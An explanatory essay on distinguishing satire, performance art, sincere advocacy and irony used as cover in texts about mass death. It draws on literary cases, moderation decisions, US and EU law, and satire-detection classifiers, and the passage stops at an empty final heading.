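# Telling satire, performance art and sincere advocacy apart in content about mass death and catastrophe

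## Four ways a text can seem to endorse mass harm

Some texts appear to call for mass killing, human extinction or another catastrophe. A few of the writers mean it. Others are mocking somebody, performing, or joking in a way that lets them later deny they meant anything. Readers, editors and judges have had to tell these apart for centuries. Online moderators now do so in bulk, as do AI developers, who must decide what a chatbot may write and which documents it learns from.

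The invented sentence "Humanity has had its turn, and the decent thing now is for all of us to die out" could appear in four kinds of text. A comic magazine might print it as the last line of a memo in which an oil company's head of sustainability proposes extinction as the one sure way to meet the firm's emissions target. That would be **satire**, which ridicules someone or something, often by pretending to hold a view the author rejects. A woman in a white robe might recite it outside the same railway station every Saturday for twenty years without ever stepping out of the role. That would be **performance art**, which she makes from her own acts and persona, and she may never say whether she means the stated view. A man who opens a manifesto with the sentence and asks for recruits is practicing **sincere advocacy**, because he means the endorsement of harm that the words express. An anonymous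 forum user might post it with a laughing face, tell anyone who objects to lighten up, and tell friends in private that he is serious. That would be **irony used as cover**, which is sincere advocacy phrased as a joke so that the author can deny meaning it.

All four cases use the same sentence and differ only in who wrote it, where it appeared and what else that person has said or done. A classifier given just the sentence has to guess based on how common each case is.

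Sincere views also differ in how bad they are. The man with the manifesto may want people to stop having children, or he may want them killed, and "die out" could mean either.

### Satire, and things that look like it

The standard example of satire about mass death is Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), narrated by a public-spirited gentleman with a scheme for the Irish poor. He counts 120,000 children born to poor parents each year, sets aside 20,000 for breeding, and would sell the other 100,000 as food at the age of one. He supplies weights and prices, and reckons that the nation will be £50,000 a year better off. Swift never breaks character, but he includes clues that the proposal is satire. The gentleman admits that the meat will be expensive and so will suit landlords, who "have already devoured most of the parents". Near the end he forbids anyone to talk to him of other remedies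 and then lists them, including taxing absentees, buying Irish goods and teaching landlords a little mercy. These remedies are sensible, and readers have generally taken them to be what Swift really wanted.

Philosophers disagree about what makes this satire. Declercq (2018), in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, holds that satire sets out both to critique and to entertain. Critique here means committed moral opposition to a target, backed by some analysis of what is wrong with it. Fox (2023), in *Satire and Stability*, gives a narrower account, in which the satirist shows that a person or institution is unfit for the authority it holds. Fox holds that laughter is always a fitting response to that mismatch, even when the work mainly makes the reader uncomfortable, as Swift's does.

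This disagreement over the word "satire" has practical consequences. Declercq grants that satire can be immoral, citing *Die Brennessel*, the Nazis' antisemitic satirical magazine. Fox denies that genuine satirists can "punch down" at the weak, so on Fox's account *Die Brennessel* presumably isn't satire at all. Declercq's usage seems safer for anyone sorting texts by danger. A magazine can have every formal feature of satire while its editors want their targets gone, so identifying a text as satire doesn't show that it is harmless.

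Irony used as cover exploits this gap. The clearest documented case comes from the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website whose 17-page style guide was leaked to the press. HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* reported that the guide's stated goal was to spread nationalism and antisemitism to the masses. According to The Forward's *Leaked Playbook Shows How The Daily Stormer Makes Anti-Semitism Cool*, contributors were to make racial slurs sound half-joking, so that outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". The guide's author then calls this a ploy and states a literal wish to gas Jews. Without the leak, outsiders could not have proved what the joking tone was for. Declercq describes a milder version, in which the label "satire" has become an excuse for malicious shock humour, as when the British broadcaster Channel 4 defended a comedian's joke about a celebrity's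 disabled son as satirical comment.

Detecting the irony would not be enough in any of these cases, because a speaker can be ironic and sincere at once. Samanani (2022) recalls a Fourth of July speech in which the abolitionist Frederick Douglass said that slavery called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument". Douglass was entirely sincere in opposing slavery. A reader who detects irony still has to work out which position the speaker is using it to support.

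### Why performance art is the hardest case

Swift's reader can find the author's own views in the list of expedients that the gentleman rejects. A performer may offer no such evidence. The woman outside the station may keep up the persona until she dies, or she may partly believe what she says. Perhaps she thinks there should be far fewer people, though she recites a call for none. The Church of Euthanasia, an American group, has similarly combined street stunts with calls for a smaller human population since the 1990s.

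The anthropologists Dominic Boyer and Alexei Yurchak have studied a related practice, called *stiob* in Russian, from the last decades of Soviet and East European socialism. The performer identifies so completely with a person or an idea that audiences often cannot tell whether the performance is support, ridicule or a mixture of the two. In an interview that accompanies Cultural Anthropology's *American Stiob*, Yurchak discusses the Yugoslav music group Laibach. Intellectuals who were fierce critics of the communist state disliked the group because they feared audiences would mistake its antifascist irony for fascist propaganda. Yurchak also thinks stiob lets performers comment on a whole political field without necessarily being sure of their own place in it.

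In Yurchak's account, the audience always learns eventually that it has been watching a parody. But an artist can refuse to reveal the parody. A patient observer with the complete record then sees twenty years of consistent behaviour, which is also what a sincere believer's record would show.

### Intent, reasonable reading and effect

People who argue about such texts are often answering different questions, and their answers can all be true of the same text. "It was a joke" is a claim about what the author meant. "Nobody sensible would take it that way" is about how a reasonable reader would understand the text, and "people got hurt" is about its effect.

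In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine*, a US appeals court had to decide whether a satirical news item could reasonably be read as fact. *Esquire*'s politics blog had reported that the publisher of a book on President Obama's supposed ineligibility for office would recall and pulp all 200,000 copies a day after release. About ninety minutes later, the magazine added a note explaining that the item was satire. The publisher and the book's author sued for defamation, alleging that customers had asked for refunds and that shops had taken the book off their shelves. Judge Rogers (2013) accepted that satire will fool some people at first. The churchmen whom Daniel Defoe ridiculed in *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, an anonymous pamphlet against religious persecution, at first welcomed it. But the legal test was whether a hypothetical reasonable reader, after time for reflection, could take the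 item as fact, and Rogers held that no such reader could.

Rogers's reasons are a useful list of cues. A committed campaigner was unlikely to reverse himself overnight. The item credited the book's author with an invented work about a faked moon landing, and quoted an unnamed source who swore a lot. The headline and a siren graphic mimicked sensationalist news sites, and *Esquire* had a history of satirical pieces. Much of this evidence is outside the text, though. The court's reasonable reader follows politics and knows both the magazine and the people it was mocking. Someone who sees the same item as a screenshot may know none of that, and a classifier given only the words doesn't have that context.

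*Esquire* meant its item as satire, and a reasonable reader would have taken it that way, but if the complaint was accurate, it still cost the publisher sales. Intent, reasonable interpretation and effect can also differ in other ways. Suppose the comic writer posts the extinction sentence as ridicule from a new account with no name or history. A reasonable reader, with nothing else to go on, concludes that somebody wants humanity gone, but thirty people scroll past and nothing happens. The forum user with the laughing face may mean what he says, while a reasonable reader laughs and one subscriber starts making plans.

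Satire can affect readers who understand it. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a study of how people respond to false news online, describes commenters who knew that posts of the kind published by the French satirical news site *Le Gorafi* were parody and still judged them "not far from the truth", or wished them true. Such comments don't show that anyone's beliefs had changed, and one of these posts was about the retirement age, so the stakes were low. A reader who understands a joke about exterminating a group of people and enjoys imagining it come true is more worrying, and a comprehension test would not identify them.

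The law on incitement also treats these matters separately. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In October 2012 a meeting of experts in Rabat adopted a six-part threshold for deciding when a statement is criminal. A short guide, *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), lists the parts as context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm, and a statement must meet all six. Recklessness does not count as intent, so a careless joke does not meet the threshold. The harm need not happen, but a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action. The extinction sentence seems to fall outside Article 20, since a call for everybody's death does not single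 out a national, racial or religious group.

Which question matters most depends on who is asking. A criminal court needs to establish the author's intent. The operator of a safety filter cares mostly about effects, but usually can't examine the author or the eventual audience, and so relies on something like the reasonable reading.

### Poe's law

**Poe's law** is the adage that, without a clear sign of intent, some readers will take a parody of extremism as sincere. It began in August 2005 during a debate about creationism on an internet forum for Christians. After one user remarked that a winking face had saved another's joke from being taken seriously, Nathan Poe replied that without some such blatant sign of humour, somebody was bound to mistake any parody of a creationist for "the genuine article" (quoted in *Poe's Law*, The Skeptic's Dictionary). People have since extended the adage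 to extremism of every kind.

People tend to overstate the adage when they repeat it. Aikin (2009), in *Poe's Law, Group Polarization, and the Epistemology of Online Religious Discourse*, describes it as roughly the claim that online parodies of religious extremism are indistinguishable from sincere extremism. Poe made the much weaker claim that for every unmarked parody, somebody will mistake it for the real thing. It doesn't follow that everybody will, or that a careful reader can't tell the difference.

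Poe's version is close to trivial when the audience is large. Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance of taking a given parody as sincere, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 readers does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99 percent. Poe's law would therefore hold even if 99 in 100 readers recognized the parody. The law gives no error rate, so anyone who cites it to show that the task is hopeless has misread it.

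Poe's law also covers only one kind of error, mistaking parody for belief. The Daily Stormer's method relies on readers making the opposite mistake and taking sincere belief for parody. Such writers can still use Poe's law as an excuse by claiming that any reader who objects missed the joke.

### When the author's own attitude is unsettled

The cases so far assume that the author knows what he or she means, though there is some doubt about the performers. Two newer terms describe cases where that assumption fails. **Irony poisoning** is a state in which someone has used irony so heavily that they can no longer reliably tell their real beliefs from their ironic ones, and may come to believe what they once repeated as a joke. Journalists applied the term in 2018 to a German man who had traded racist memes and Nazi greetings online before he tried to set fire to a house sheltering refugees.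 **Post-irony** is a way of writing or making things that mixes earnest and ironic intent, often by treating something absurd with apparent seriousness. It needn't involve any change in the maker, who may leave the mixture unresolved on purpose.

Both make texts harder to label. People who build a dataset with the labels "sincere" and "satirical" assume that each text has a true label, which a careful enough investigator could find. But a user might share the same extermination joke in January and in December, finding it merely outrageous the first time and agreeing with it the second. In some month in between, there may have been no fact, for the user or anyone else, about whether the user meant it. If two labellers disagree about a post from that month, perhaps neither is mistaken.

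One can still ask the other two questions, which are how a reasonable reader would take the June post and whether it moved anyone to do anything. The diagnosis itself also calls for caution, because a sincere advocate could later use "I no longer knew whether I meant it" as cover, just as they could use "I was joking".

### How researchers count the mistakes

When a text does have a true label, a judge can misclassify it in two ways. A **false positive** is satire, art or other harmless content that the judge treats as sincere advocacy of harm. A **false negative** is sincere advocacy of harm that the judge treats as harmless. Legal systems can make both errors at once. The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (OHCHR, 2013), which contains the full Rabat plan, criticizes authorities for failing to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to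 persecute members of minorities.

Suppose a filter examines 100 texts, of which 20 are sincere advocacy and 80 are harmless. The **base rate**, the share of texts examined that are sincere advocacy, is 20 percent. (In most real collections it is probably much lower, which lowers precision even if the filter stays the same.) The filter flags 25 texts, of which 15 are advocacy, so it has made 10 false positives and 5 false negatives.

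**Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly of the sought kind, here 15 out of 25, or 60 percent. **Recall** is the share of that kind that gets flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. Either is easy to raise at the other's expense. A filter that flagged all 100 texts would have perfect recall and a precision of 20 percent. Researchers therefore often report the **F1 score**, the harmonic mean of the two:

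F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the filter in the example, this comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers it combines, so the filter that flags everything gets only 0.33, compared with 0.60 under an ordinary average.

All these figures depend on which class the researchers call "positive", meaning the kind of text they are looking for. *Analyzing Political Parody in Social Media* (2020), an early study of parody accounts on Twitter, uses parody as the positive class, so a false positive there is a genuine tweet that the system classifies as parody. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024), which tested earlier GPT models, uses extremism as the positive class. In one false negative from that study, GPT-4 had been given longer guidance and identified extremist language in a post, but did not classify the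 post as extremist.

The choice can change the apparent quality of a system whose decisions are exactly the same. Here is the filter from the example again, scored both ways:

| Class counted as positive | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere advocacy | 15 of 25 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0.67 |
| Harmless content | 70 of 75 (93%) | 70 of 80 (88%) | 0.90 |

Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes to get **macro-F1**, which is about 0.78 here. If all the harmless texts were satire, the developers could advertise a satire detector with an F1 of 0.90, even though it would mislabel a quarter of the sincere advocacy as satire.

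## How people have judged real cases

Filling in a table like that one requires first finding out which texts were sincere. In the cases below, people tried to do this, not always successfully, using confessions, interviews, the conventions of a cartoon and, once, the aftermath of a bombing.

### *Report from Iron Mountain*

In October 1967, Dial Press in New York published *Report from Iron Mountain*, supposedly the leaked findings of a secret government panel. Columbia Journalism Review recounts an accompanying rumour that the Kennedy administration had asked the panel how permanent peace would affect the country's economy and social stability. The panel answered that peace would be dangerous and that endless war might be good for the United States. If the panel had been real, its answer would have been an official endorsement of mass death.

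Leonard Lewin, a freelance writer, had made it all up. According to Boynton in *A Lefty Reunion*, the satirical editor Victor Navasky and his staff got the idea from talk of a "peace scare" and recruited Lewin to write the supposedly suppressed report. The hoaxers worked to remove the kind of clues Swift had left for his readers. E. L. Doctorow, then Dial's editor-in-chief and later a famous novelist, presented the manuscript to his own sales staff as serious non-fiction. When people asked Lewin where it came from, he said he was permitted to tell them only that "it is what it is".

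Officials in the Johnson administration looked for a real report behind the book and decided that there was none. Other readers disagreed about what it was. Some called it "grimly serious" and others "leg-pulling satire", according to a news article of the time preserved in Steamshovel Press' *Iron Mountain, 1967*. *Esquire* then ran a 28,000-word extract. Shesol's *Before QAnon and the Deep State, There Was Iron Mountain* quotes the editors' warning that it was "so depressing that you may not be able to take it". More than forty years later, the magazine's record of satire helped it to win *Farah*.

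Lewin confessed in 1972 that he had written the book himself. That settled the matter for most people, but conspiracy theorists still cite the book as genuine. Someone who thinks the government suppressed the report would expect a denial either way, so the confession gives them no reason to change their mind. Other evidence is harder to explain away. Lewin's collaborators told the same story as he did. And when Liberty Lobby, a far-right group, reissued the book around 1990 as a government document that anyone could copy, Lewin sued for copyright infringement, which would have been a strange risk to take if he had not written it. The two sides settled.

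### Three calls to stop having children

**Anti-natalism** is the view that people should not have children, usually because the children will suffer or because humans do damage. A performance artist, a cheerful campaigner and a bomber have all promoted some version of it.

The artist is Chris Korda, a techno musician and software developer. In 1992 she reported that "The Being" had visited her in a dream, and that year she and Robert Kimberk, known as Pastor Kim, founded the Church of Euthanasia. Its slogan was "Save the planet, kill yourself", its one commandment was "Thou Shalt Not Procreate", and its four pillars were suicide, abortion, sodomy and cannibalism. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* lists a 1995 campaign to make the Unabomber president while the serial bomber was still at large. The US tax authorities granted the Church tax-exempt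 status the same year, but they presumably checked its paperwork and not whether its members were sincere.

The details behind the slogan contain signs of a joke. According to Vice, cannibalism is mandatory only for people who "insist on eating flesh", and then only if the person being eaten is already dead, and sodomy is "optional, but strongly encouraged". A member who followed these rules exactly would not kill anybody else.

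The concern behind the jokes seems to be real, though. According to Vice, Korda saw voluntary population reduction as the only workable answer to the destruction of the environment. Nearly thirty years later, in Document Journal's *The Gospel of Chris Korda* (2020), she said that humans cope badly with slow threats of their own making, and that she expected future generations to "resent us bitterly". She still had the persona's sense of humour, adding that an asteroid would make extinction quicker and more egalitarian. CLOT Magazine's *An Ecological Provocatrice, a reflection on Chris Korda’s universe* reports that she prefers to be called a "science pragmatist" rather than an "anti-humanist", and suggests that people have often misconstrued the slogan.

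So Korda probably does mean that people should greatly reduce their numbers by not having children. It is harder to say how literally she ever meant the second half of the slogan. Even her admirers describe the message differently. *The (Wo)man of the Future*, the programme for a retrospective at the French art venue Le Confort Moderne, presents the Church as thirty years of "song, protest, art and culture jamming". It then sums up the Church's teaching as "ceasing procreation and culling mankind", although culling, unlike choosing not to have children, is not voluntary.

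A moderator may not need to decide whether the person who printed the slogan was performing. Either way, it could be dangerous for a reader who is already thinking about suicide, and that might be reason enough to keep it off some pages.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement looks more like a spoof than the Church does, but it is much easier to judge. Les Knight, an environmentalist from Portland, Oregon, started it in the early 1990s. Supporters pronounce its initials, VHEMT, as "vehement", and its motto is "May we live long and die out". Knight is serious, though he jokes so readily that many people conclude he can't be. He had a vasectomy in his twenties, long before he named the movement, and for three decades he has told interviewers that the rest of nature would recover if everybody chose to stop having children. He opposes killing and compulsion, and he wants people already here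 to live out their lives.

Knight sincerely advocates extinction, though nobody would die any sooner if everyone took his advice. He uses humour, not irony, to make this unwelcome view easier to listen to, and he will confirm the view to anyone who asks, which a writer using irony as cover would not do.

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI identified the bomber as Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, who died in the blast. The explosion injured four other people, according to KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation*, but no patients were at the clinic that day. The head of the FBI's Los Angeles office called the attack terrorism.

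Investigators soon found anti-natalist writings. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described a website, apparently connected to the bombing, whose author argued for a war against "pro-lifers". Bartkus seems to have used that term for more than opponents of abortion. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) quotes a recording in which he allegedly said that he was "anti-life" and that IVF was "kind of the epitome of pro-life ideology". Posts attributed to him also used the word "pro-mortalist", which Law & Crime explained as opposition to birth without consent. Philosophers would usually call that view anti-natalism, which does not object to anyone staying alive, and keep "pro-mortalism" for the stronger view that people are better off dead.

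After the bombing, it was hard to believe that Bartkus had been joking, but it is much less clear what a careful reader could have concluded beforehand. Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with helping to supply him. According to court papers described by OPB, Park had posted in an anti-natalist forum on Reddit for nearly ten years. In 2016 he wrote about recruiting others to the movement, which he called hopeful, and allegedly said that for people who are "lost and distraught, death is always an option". Relatives told investigators that he had made pro-mortalist remarks since high school. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no jury weighed these allegations.

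His posts look like warnings in hindsight, but a moderator in 2016 would have seen a bleak sentence on a forum where people are normally bleak about existence. Most people who write such sentences never hurt anyone. Bartkus shared his basic premise with Korda and Knight, and the difference in their writing was that he wanted to fight the people who rejected it.

### The "Two Buttons" meme

In the "two buttons" cartoon, a sweating man can't decide which of two red buttons to press. On 24 December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a version with a Turkish flag in place of the man's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The user put a "thinking face" emoji before the cartoon and posted it as a comment on a page that discusses religion from a secular point of view. The picture it replied to showed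 someone in a niqab and had nothing to do with Armenia.

A user in Sri Lanka reported the comment. Two moderators agreed that it broke the rules but disagreed about which one. The first chose the hate speech rule, and the second chose the rule against cruel and insensitive content, which Facebook used to remove the comment. When the commenter appealed, Facebook upheld the removal but decided that the comment was hate speech, and it didn't tell the commenter that the reason had changed.

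The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions and can overrule them. According to the Board's *“Two buttons” meme*, Facebook (now Meta) did not object to the first button, because its ban on Holocaust denial did not cover other genocides. The second button broke the rule against calling all members of an ethnic group criminals. Users could repeat hate speech to condemn it, but only if they made their intention clear, and Facebook argued that the sweating figure might be either condemning or embracing the two statements.

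The majority of the Board disagreed. People normally use this meme to point out a contradiction, and the flag showed that the contradiction was the Turkish government's. The majority read the comment as an attack on that government for denying the genocide while also justifying it, and they took the emoji as sarcasm. They thought it would be wrong to delete a comment supporting Armenians in the name of protecting them, and they found no sign that it made discrimination or violence more likely. They also thought that satire would lose some of its effect if people had to declare their intent.

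A minority agreed that satire deserves protection but did not think this was clearly satire, because the user might believe both statements. The user had said in the appeal that the comment pointed out "the irony of a particular historical event", but the minority did not think this adequately explained the joke. They held that satirists can be ambiguous, but must make clear whether they are attacking the Turkish government or the Armenian people.

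The majority seems right about the cartoon. The man sweats because he wants to press both buttons and can't do so consistently, and a sincere denier of the genocide would have little reason to draw attention to that contradiction. But a reader has to know the format to see this. Someone who doesn't know it sees only a flag and two vile sentences, and could reasonably share the minority's doubts.

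The Board ordered Facebook to restore the comment. It had also learned that the company had dropped a general exception for humour from its hate speech rules and kept a narrower one for satire, which it had never told users about. The Board made five recommendations:

- Tell users which rule the company is actually enforcing, and let them appeal again if that changes.
- Publish the satire exception.
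- Give moderators enough time to judge satire, and access to local staff who know the background.
- Let users say in an appeal that an exception covers their post.
- Give appeals of that kind priority for human review.

Meta has made more visible progress on publishing rules than on giving moderators time. In a June 2021 response, which appears in its *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023), it promised a new framework for assessing satire. The comedians, academics, journalists and satirical publications it had consulted said that intent was key but hard to assess. They added that the target is often a clue to intent because true satire does not "punch down", a view close to Fox's. But only regional and specialist teams would use the framework. Meta said it could not immediately extend such assessments to its ordinary moderators, who would have had to escalate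 more posts and work more slowly.

In November 2021 Meta added an allowance for satire to seven of its policies, including those on hate speech and on dangerous organizations, for use when it has "the necessary context". Under the wording in Meta's *Hateful conduct*, which was still in force in October 2026, satirical content may stay up only if its author is ridiculing the offending parts or attributing them to someone else to criticize them. This test concerns the author's intent, but a moderator will usually have to apply it as the Board's majority did, by asking how an informed reader would take the post.

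Since 2023 users have also been able to add context when they appeal. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) reports more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024 alone. In March 2024 the Board published *Elon Musk Satire*, about an Instagram post with an invented exchange in which someone defends Hitler and the Ku Klux Klan and Musk replies "Looking into this". Meta had removed the post under its policy on dangerous organizations, one of seven policies with a satire allowance, and restored it only after the Board contacted the company. The Board added that nobody outside Meta could verify whether the company had improved its procedures for judging satire, because Meta had published no evidence of it.

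Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy, which matters most for jokes about killing, is not among the seven policies. In its June 2026 form, it has an exception for people who share a threat to condemn it or raise awareness, and Meta acknowledges in it that people often call for violence without being serious, but it has no clause on satire. Satirists who speak in the voice of a killer therefore depend on a moderator recognizing the condemnation. Three posts about abortion used some version of "we will kill you" to caricature the other side's position. Six of the seven human reviewers took the posts for death threats. The Oversight Board found that nobody could reasonably read them that way, and Meta restored all three.

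Meta changed its moderation policy again in 2025, saying it would stop scanning proactively for "less severe policy violations" and aim its automated systems at terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud (The Star, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). This probably means that automated systems remove less satire and that more sincere hatred stays up until somebody reports it. Meta gave no data on error rates, so the size of either effect is hard to judge.

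### Threats in American law and terrorist content in European law

The US Constitution does not protect "true threats", which are serious expressions that a speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court had to decide what prosecutors must prove about the speaker's state of mind. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some were banal, but others implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. He kept opening new accounts after she blocked him. She slept badly, stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The Colorado courts convicted him under an objective standard, which required only that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening.

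The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Justice Kagan wrote in the opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that the state must also prove recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware of a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence and went ahead anyway. Her main reason was that people who fear punishment for an innocent misunderstanding will avoid saying many lawful things. She declined to require proof that the speaker wanted to threaten, because that would make real threats too hard to prosecute.

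Under the Counterman test, prosecutors therefore have to show that a reasonable person would read the words as a threat and that the speaker realized they might be read that way. They don't have to show that he intended to carry out any violence, or even to frighten anyone. The effect on the recipient isn't part of the constitutional test; the singer's distress mattered because the Colorado stalking statute required it.

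Under this rule, someone who sends a named person a death threat with a laughing face, knowing that the recipient may well believe it, has been reckless even if they meant the face ironically. If a defendant had followed the Daily Stormer style guide's advice to keep outsiders guessing, prosecutors could cite the guide as evidence that the defendant knew the threat might be believed. But the rule applies only to threats, and a general call for humanity to die out threatens nobody in particular. Prosecutors would have to treat it as incitement, for which US courts require that the speaker intended to produce imminent disorder. American law on incitement is therefore closer than its law on threats to the Rabat threshold, under which recklessness doesn't count as intent.

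Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would not have made recklessness the standard for every kind of threat case. She worried about drunken jokes and teenagers who repeat language from online forums. She also quoted an earlier judge's warning that speakers on the fringes of society "have more to fear", because their rhetoric is more likely to strike a reasonable person as threatening even when they only want to make a point. She added that outsiders more often misread religious and cultural minorities. If she is right, reasonable readers tend to mistake the rhetoric of people like Korda for threats.

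The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) normally gives hosting companies one hour to comply with an order to remove terrorist content. It covers material that incites people to terrorist offences, including by glorifying past attacks, if the material also causes "a danger that one or more such offences may be committed", as quoted in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force*. Authorities and hosts should consider the material's wording, context and potential for harm. It also counts heavily if the material comes from a person or group on the EU's terrorism list.

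The regulation exempts material disseminated for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to counter terrorism, and it protects polemical views in public debate. It doesn't list satire separately, but satire would presumably count as art or polemic. Calling something art is not enough. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) notes that an assessment must determine whether that really is the purpose.

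The EU test involves all three questions. The assessor first considers effect, meaning the danger the material poses, which requires reading the words in context. The exemption then depends on the intent of whoever disseminates the material, who may not be the author. A museum can therefore exhibit a sincere terrorist manifesto, but if a terrorist group circulates somebody's satire to recruit people, the satirist's good intentions don't protect the group's copy.

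European and American law could easily treat the Palm Springs website differently. If its author publicly urged people to attack those who favour procreation, a European authority could probably have ordered its removal before anyone acted. An American prosecutor would have struggled to bring a case before the bombing, because a declaration of war with no named victim and no date is probably neither a true threat nor incitement to imminent disorder.

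### The evidence that decided the cases

Some of the useful cues were in the texts themselves, such as the Turkish flag and the Church of Euthanasia's rules on cannibalism. Most were somewhere else:

| Evidence | Where it helped | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The author's history | Knight has made the same argument for decades | A performer who never drops the persona leaves a similar record |
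| Venue | *Esquire*'s record of satire counted in its favour in *Farah* | *Esquire* also printed the Iron Mountain extract with a straight face |
| Audience | People who knew the "two buttons" format could see the contradiction | Posts also reach people who don't know the format |
| Later statements | Lewin confessed; Korda explained her environmental views in interviews | A sincere advocate can claim afterwards to have been joking |
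| Conduct | Lewin sued over his copyright, Knight had a vasectomy, and Bartkus bombed a clinic | Most people with extreme views never act on them, so inaction proves little |

Conduct is the most convincing of these because anybody can type "only joking" or "I mean every word", but few people will have surgery or go to court to keep up a pretence. However, it often comes too late. Lewin waited about five years to confess, and the best evidence of what Bartkus meant was the attack that a moderator would have wanted to prevent.

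A platform, at least, can check history and venue much earlier, by looking up an author's previous posts and seeing which page a comment is on. That might have resolved the "Two Buttons" case in a few minutes. If the user had spent years denying the genocide, or campaigning for its recognition, the five-member panel would have had little to disagree about. The Board's published reasoning covers the flag, the emoji, the format and the user's short statement, but does not mention anyone checking the user's other posts.

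## How classifiers recognise satire and irony

An automatic satire classifier usually receives only the words of a post, and sometimes a picture, while a moderator can also look up who posted it and where. To build a classifier, developers collect texts and label each one as satire or something else. They then decide how much of each text to give the classifier, train or prompt it, and score its answers on texts they kept back. Choices at every step can raise the score without making the classifier better at recognising satire.

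### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label articles as satirical or factual is by publication. If everything in *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, counts as satire and everything from a news agency counts as factual, one person can label a hundred thousand articles in an afternoon without reading any of them.

Social media posts rarely come from an outlet with a known purpose, so developers have often relied on hashtags instead. They label a post ironic if its author added "#irony" or "#sarcasm", then delete the tag before giving the post to the classifier. The label at least records what the author claimed to mean, but people tend to add these tags when they worry that readers will miss the irony. The resulting dataset therefore has too little irony that seemed too obvious to need a tag, and too little that the author wanted some readers to miss. For example, a contributor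 following the Daily Stormer's style guide would have had no reason to add a tag.

Developers can also ask authors what they meant, which is slow, or pay outside readers to label the texts. These readers only know how a text comes across, so their labels are closer to the reasonable reading than to the author's intent.

Burfoot and Baldwin (2009), in *Automatic Satire Detection*, introduced the task of telling true newswire articles from satirical ones. They used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that represents each article as a list of numbers and looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes. According to Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut (2017), in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, the numbers described the headline, profanity and slang. Burfoot and Baldwin also estimated each article's absurdity by using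 Google to check the combination of people and things it named. A search based on a story in which the Pope opens a hamburger restaurant in Antarctica, for example, should return few matches.

These features resemble the cues that Judge Rogers listed in *Farah* four years later. Her reasonable reader also knew that *Esquire* had a history of satire, but knowing a publication's history can mislead a classifier.

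### Recognizing the outlet instead of the joke

A classifier trained to detect satire can learn to recognise particular websites instead. Suppose a developer takes all the satire from two websites and all the factual news from three. One satirical site calls its characters "local man" and ends every article with the same joke about its editor. The other always puts the name of a town in capitals. A classifier can label nearly every article correctly by learning these habits, and it will also score well in testing if the test articles come from the same five sites. But it may fail on satire from other sites.

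The outlet is a confounding variable because it correlates with the label and can account for the classifier's success. In 2019, Robert McHardy, Heike Adel and Roman Klinger studied models with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when the model combines the words into a judgement. They found that the models relied on superficial signs of the source rather than features of satire, as Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) recount in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*.

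McHardy and colleagues' remedy was adversarial training. The name usually suggests protection against attackers, but the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) notes that their purpose was to control for the publication. In a typical system of this kind, a neural network turns each article into a list of numbers, and two classifiers then use that same list. One predicts whether the article is satire. The other, the adversary, tries to name the outlet. Training improves the adversary as far as possible, while it pushes the network towards numbers that help the satire classifier and hinder the adversary. The network therefore minimizes something like

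satire error − λ × outlet error

where λ sets how much it matters to hide the outlet. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the running joke about the editor becomes a liability, because it gives the outlet away.

The network can't completely hide which outlet an article came from. In the example, knowing that an article is satire already narrows its source to two of the five websites, so a very large λ would make the network discard the satire signal as well. At best, the adversary will be unable to distinguish between the two satirical sites or among the three news sites. Smădu and colleagues report that adversarial training helped the models focus on content. It can do little about habits that all the satirical outlets in a collection share, such as a fondness for certain politicians.

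*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) describes a collection of political satire and fake news from 2018. Text classifiers trained on such data learned stylistic shortcuts rather than what the jokes were about.

Developers can also remove some shortcuts by changing the classifier's input. Goldwasser and Zhang (2016), in *Understanding Satirical Articles Using Common-Sense*, argued that recognizing satire takes common-sense inference about who would do what. Their model groups the people and things in an article into general categories so that it can handle new situations. For example, if it has learned that heads of state don't usually queue for discounted televisions, it could apply that pattern to a head of state who wasn't in its training data.

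Yang and colleagues noticed that satirical cues often appear in certain paragraphs rather than throughout a document, so their model examines paragraphs as well as whole articles. *A Modest Proposal* shows why this matters. Its opening paragraphs could come from a sober pamphlet about poverty, and a classifier that averaged over the whole text might miss the proposal to eat children amid the calculations around it.

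### Prompting and fine-tuning on Romanian satire

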